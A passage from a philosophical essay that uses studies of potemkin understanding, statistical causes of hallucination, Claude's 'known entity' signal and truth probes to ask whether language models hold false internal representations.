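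The "potemkin rate", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, is the share of these further questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Random guessing would be right half the time on the judging task, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share there to make a rate of 1 correspond to chance.

| Task | All seven models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
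| Judging examples | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the judgements were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

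Mancoridis and colleagues hold that people don't fail in this way. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. They support their claim about people with examples rather than a measured human error rate. Some of the tasks also require skill beyond understanding, and many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one.

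A correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues looked at cases where a model had also judged several examples correctly. They found that its performance on further examples was only modestly better. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for 2026 models.

A second test measured how often models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in 1.5%.

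In a third test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had made slightly wrong on purpose. On average, 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because an unintended error that the model grades as correct isn't counted. Claude 3.5 did best on this test and second worst on the test for contradictions, so the two tests probably measure different weaknesses.

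Calling a state false doesn't explain these failures well. When a person has the wrong idea of a haiku, that idea causes both a wrong definition and wrong haikus. GPT-4o defined ABAB correctly, so a single false state about rhyme schemes can't explain both its definition and its poem. The sceptic's simple explanation is that definitions of ABAB are common in the training text, and the states that produce them have little influence on how the model completes a poem. This explanation doesn't require any state to be about rhyme.

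The realist can answer that the model has several states with narrower contents, one of which might concern how people define the rhyme scheme and another whether two given words rhyme. Similarly, the edited language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when a prompt mentioned the tower, but not when it mentioned Rome. Narrower contents predict the mixed results better than one broad concept does. They also allow a state to be false, since the one that led to the final word may have misrepresented how that word sounds.

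However, the potemkin rate can't show whether such a state exists, because it is calculated only from outputs. To test for one, researchers would have to find the state that carries the sound of the final word and change it. If the model then completed the poem correctly and stopped making mistakes about that word in other poems, one false state would explain several errors. If the change repaired only that one line, the sceptic's description would explain the result equally well.

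The last step of GPT-4o's example also bears on whether the system can detect its own errors. The model judged the word correctly, but only when asked about it. Nothing in its processing had stopped it from giving the wrong word in the first place.

### Why models make up birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical account of fabricated answers, which researchers often call "hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

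Their account compares producing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are correct and the other half are random errors. We can use a language model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, namely 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

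Here $|V|$ is the number of possible valid answers and $|E|$ the number of possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of poor calibration, the difference between how often the model's own outputs get more than the threshold probability and how often statements from the training data do. A model therefore produces errors at least twice as often as it makes mistakes in sorting, apart from two corrections that are usually small.

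If the training text never mentions a person, the model has no information about their birthday. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the sorting method rejects every date, including the right one. Correct statements make up half the mixture, so the sorting error is 1/2. The first correction is 1/364, and $\delta$ is zero because no date exceeds the threshold. The model must therefore be wrong at least 99.725% of the time. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

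How often such errors happen depends on how many facts the training data lack. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pre-training. This assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as they appear in the data.

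The exact theorem subtracts several more terms, which are small only for large data sets. If 20% of birthday statements are seen only once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million statements and about 19% for a billion.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result, which left out prompts and the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates that version and adds new lower bounds. It also points out that the earlier bound becomes empty once the training data are large enough, unless there is a further assumption about how probable the different facts are.

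Pre-training tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model's outputs exceeded the threshold too often, scaling down their probabilities would lower the loss, and gradient descent usually finds such improvements. But fabrication isn't inevitable, because a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise prints "I don't know" never makes up a birthday.

Kalai and colleagues think that fabrication persists through later training because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being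 right is above 90%.

This account makes it harder to infer a false state from a false answer. The made-up date is false, but a state that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is as accurate as possible without information about the date. A definite claim appears only when the program picks a date to print, so a false state doesn't explain the error. It isn't quite right to say that the state was active outside its usual conditions either, because training encourages the model to spread probability over dates it can't distinguish.

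The proof suits a sceptic because it needs no theory of content. It takes the division into valid answers and errors as given, and it applies to any method that fits a distribution of text, including one that only keeps counts. A realist can accept the proof and say that the state represents the model's uncertainty correctly. The mistake then seems to lie in the step from the state to the words. Similarly, a person who doesn't know a date but states one anyway can say something false without having a false belief about the date.

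### A signal for familiar names

For some fabrications, researchers have found an internal state that is a better candidate for falsehood. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. By default, the model tends to decline questions about a person. A "known entity" signal, normally active for familiar names, suppresses that response and lets the model answer. Some fabrications occur when the signal is active but the model lacks the relevant fact. The researchers also caused a fabrication by activating the signal for an invented name.

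This intervention is good evidence that the model uses the signal. It does not show that most fabrications arise this way, or that current models work like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

A scientist's name might appear in thousands of news stories in the training text, while her papers are hardly mentioned. When a user asks for the title of one of her papers, the signal becomes active and the model makes up a title. The signal is false if it means that the model has the answer, but true if it means only that the name is familiar, in which case the error lies in later layers that treat familiarity as a sign of knowledge.

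This is the same dispute as the one about the grass unit. Neander's theory supports reading the signal as "this name is familiar", because familiar names activate it. Shea's theory supports "I have the answer", if training rewarded the model for answering when it had the facts and declining when it didn't. On Shea's reading, the signal misrepresents the model's own knowledge when a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts.

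Treating the signal as a false representation does predict more than one mistake. A model that wrongly represents itself as knowing about the scientist should also make up her university and the year of her doctorate. But the sceptic can predict these mistakes without mentioning falsehood, because a signal that suppresses refusals for her name will do so for any question about her. The realist may have an advantage in explaining why the model has this signal. It usually leads to good answers because facts are usually available about people with familiar names, and it fails for the scientist because her name is familiar but the facts are unavailable. The sceptic can accept this explanation too, but it includes a standard of success that the phrase "outside its usual conditions" leaves out.

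### Signs of truth during wrong answers

The known-entity signal is active when perhaps it should not be. In other cases, the activations contain a sign that an answer is wrong, but the model gives it anyway. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for such signs in four language models with seven or eight billion weights, using ten sets of questions. They recorded each model's activations as it answered, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.

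The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the table compares probes at these tokens with the best of several measures based on the model's output scores. Each number is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

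| Questions | Output scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pronouns (Winobias) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Orgad and colleagues then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. Suppose the model answers "New Haven" 24 times and "Hartford" six times. A majority vote picks the wrong city, but the probe may give "Hartford" a higher score. Choosing by probe improved accuracy on all three sets of questions. The gains were largest where the model showed no preference for the right answer, reaching 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error.

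Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one, but their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. The probe read the activations for whichever answer the model had written, and it could tell "Hartford" from "New Haven". This doesn't show that the activations also encoded "Hartford" while the model was writing "New Haven".

The sign of truth also doesn't seem to be general. When a probe trained on one set of questions was tested on another, it often did little better than the model's output scores. Probes transferred mainly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues infer that the models have several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. A sceptic can reply that the probes found several correlates of being right, and that the results don't show that any of them is a notion of truth. Levinstein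 and Herrmann's probes also generalized poorly to negated statements.

Another result fits the realist's view better. Orgad and colleagues trained further probes to predict how the model would behave if it answered a question many times. These probes scored between 0.84 and 0.90 at identifying questions to which the model gave many different answers, but only between 0.59 and 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. If a repeated mistake comes from something like a false belief, we would expect few internal signs of doubt. The sceptic can reply that a strong association between two names would also produce few such signs.

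Whether the sign of truth is true or false depends on how the model uses it. Suppose the activations at "New Haven" contain the pattern that usually accompanies wrong answers. If this pattern means "this answer is wrong", it is correct, and the model's error lies in not using it. But the experiments give no evidence that the model uses the pattern. If it doesn't, then on Harding's criteria the pattern carries information about the answer without representing anything, like the second grass unit, whose output weight was zero.

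For the same reason, the pattern doesn't yet amount to an error that the system itself detects. The researchers could tell from the activations that an answer was probably wrong, but they had trained the probe on answers they had already marked right or wrong. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers could strengthen it while the model writes a correct answer and see whether the model hesitates or corrects itself, then weaken it during a wrong answer and see whether any hesitation disappears. If the model took back correct answers because of the pattern, we could say the pattern was false about those answers, and its falsehood would explain why the model took them back.
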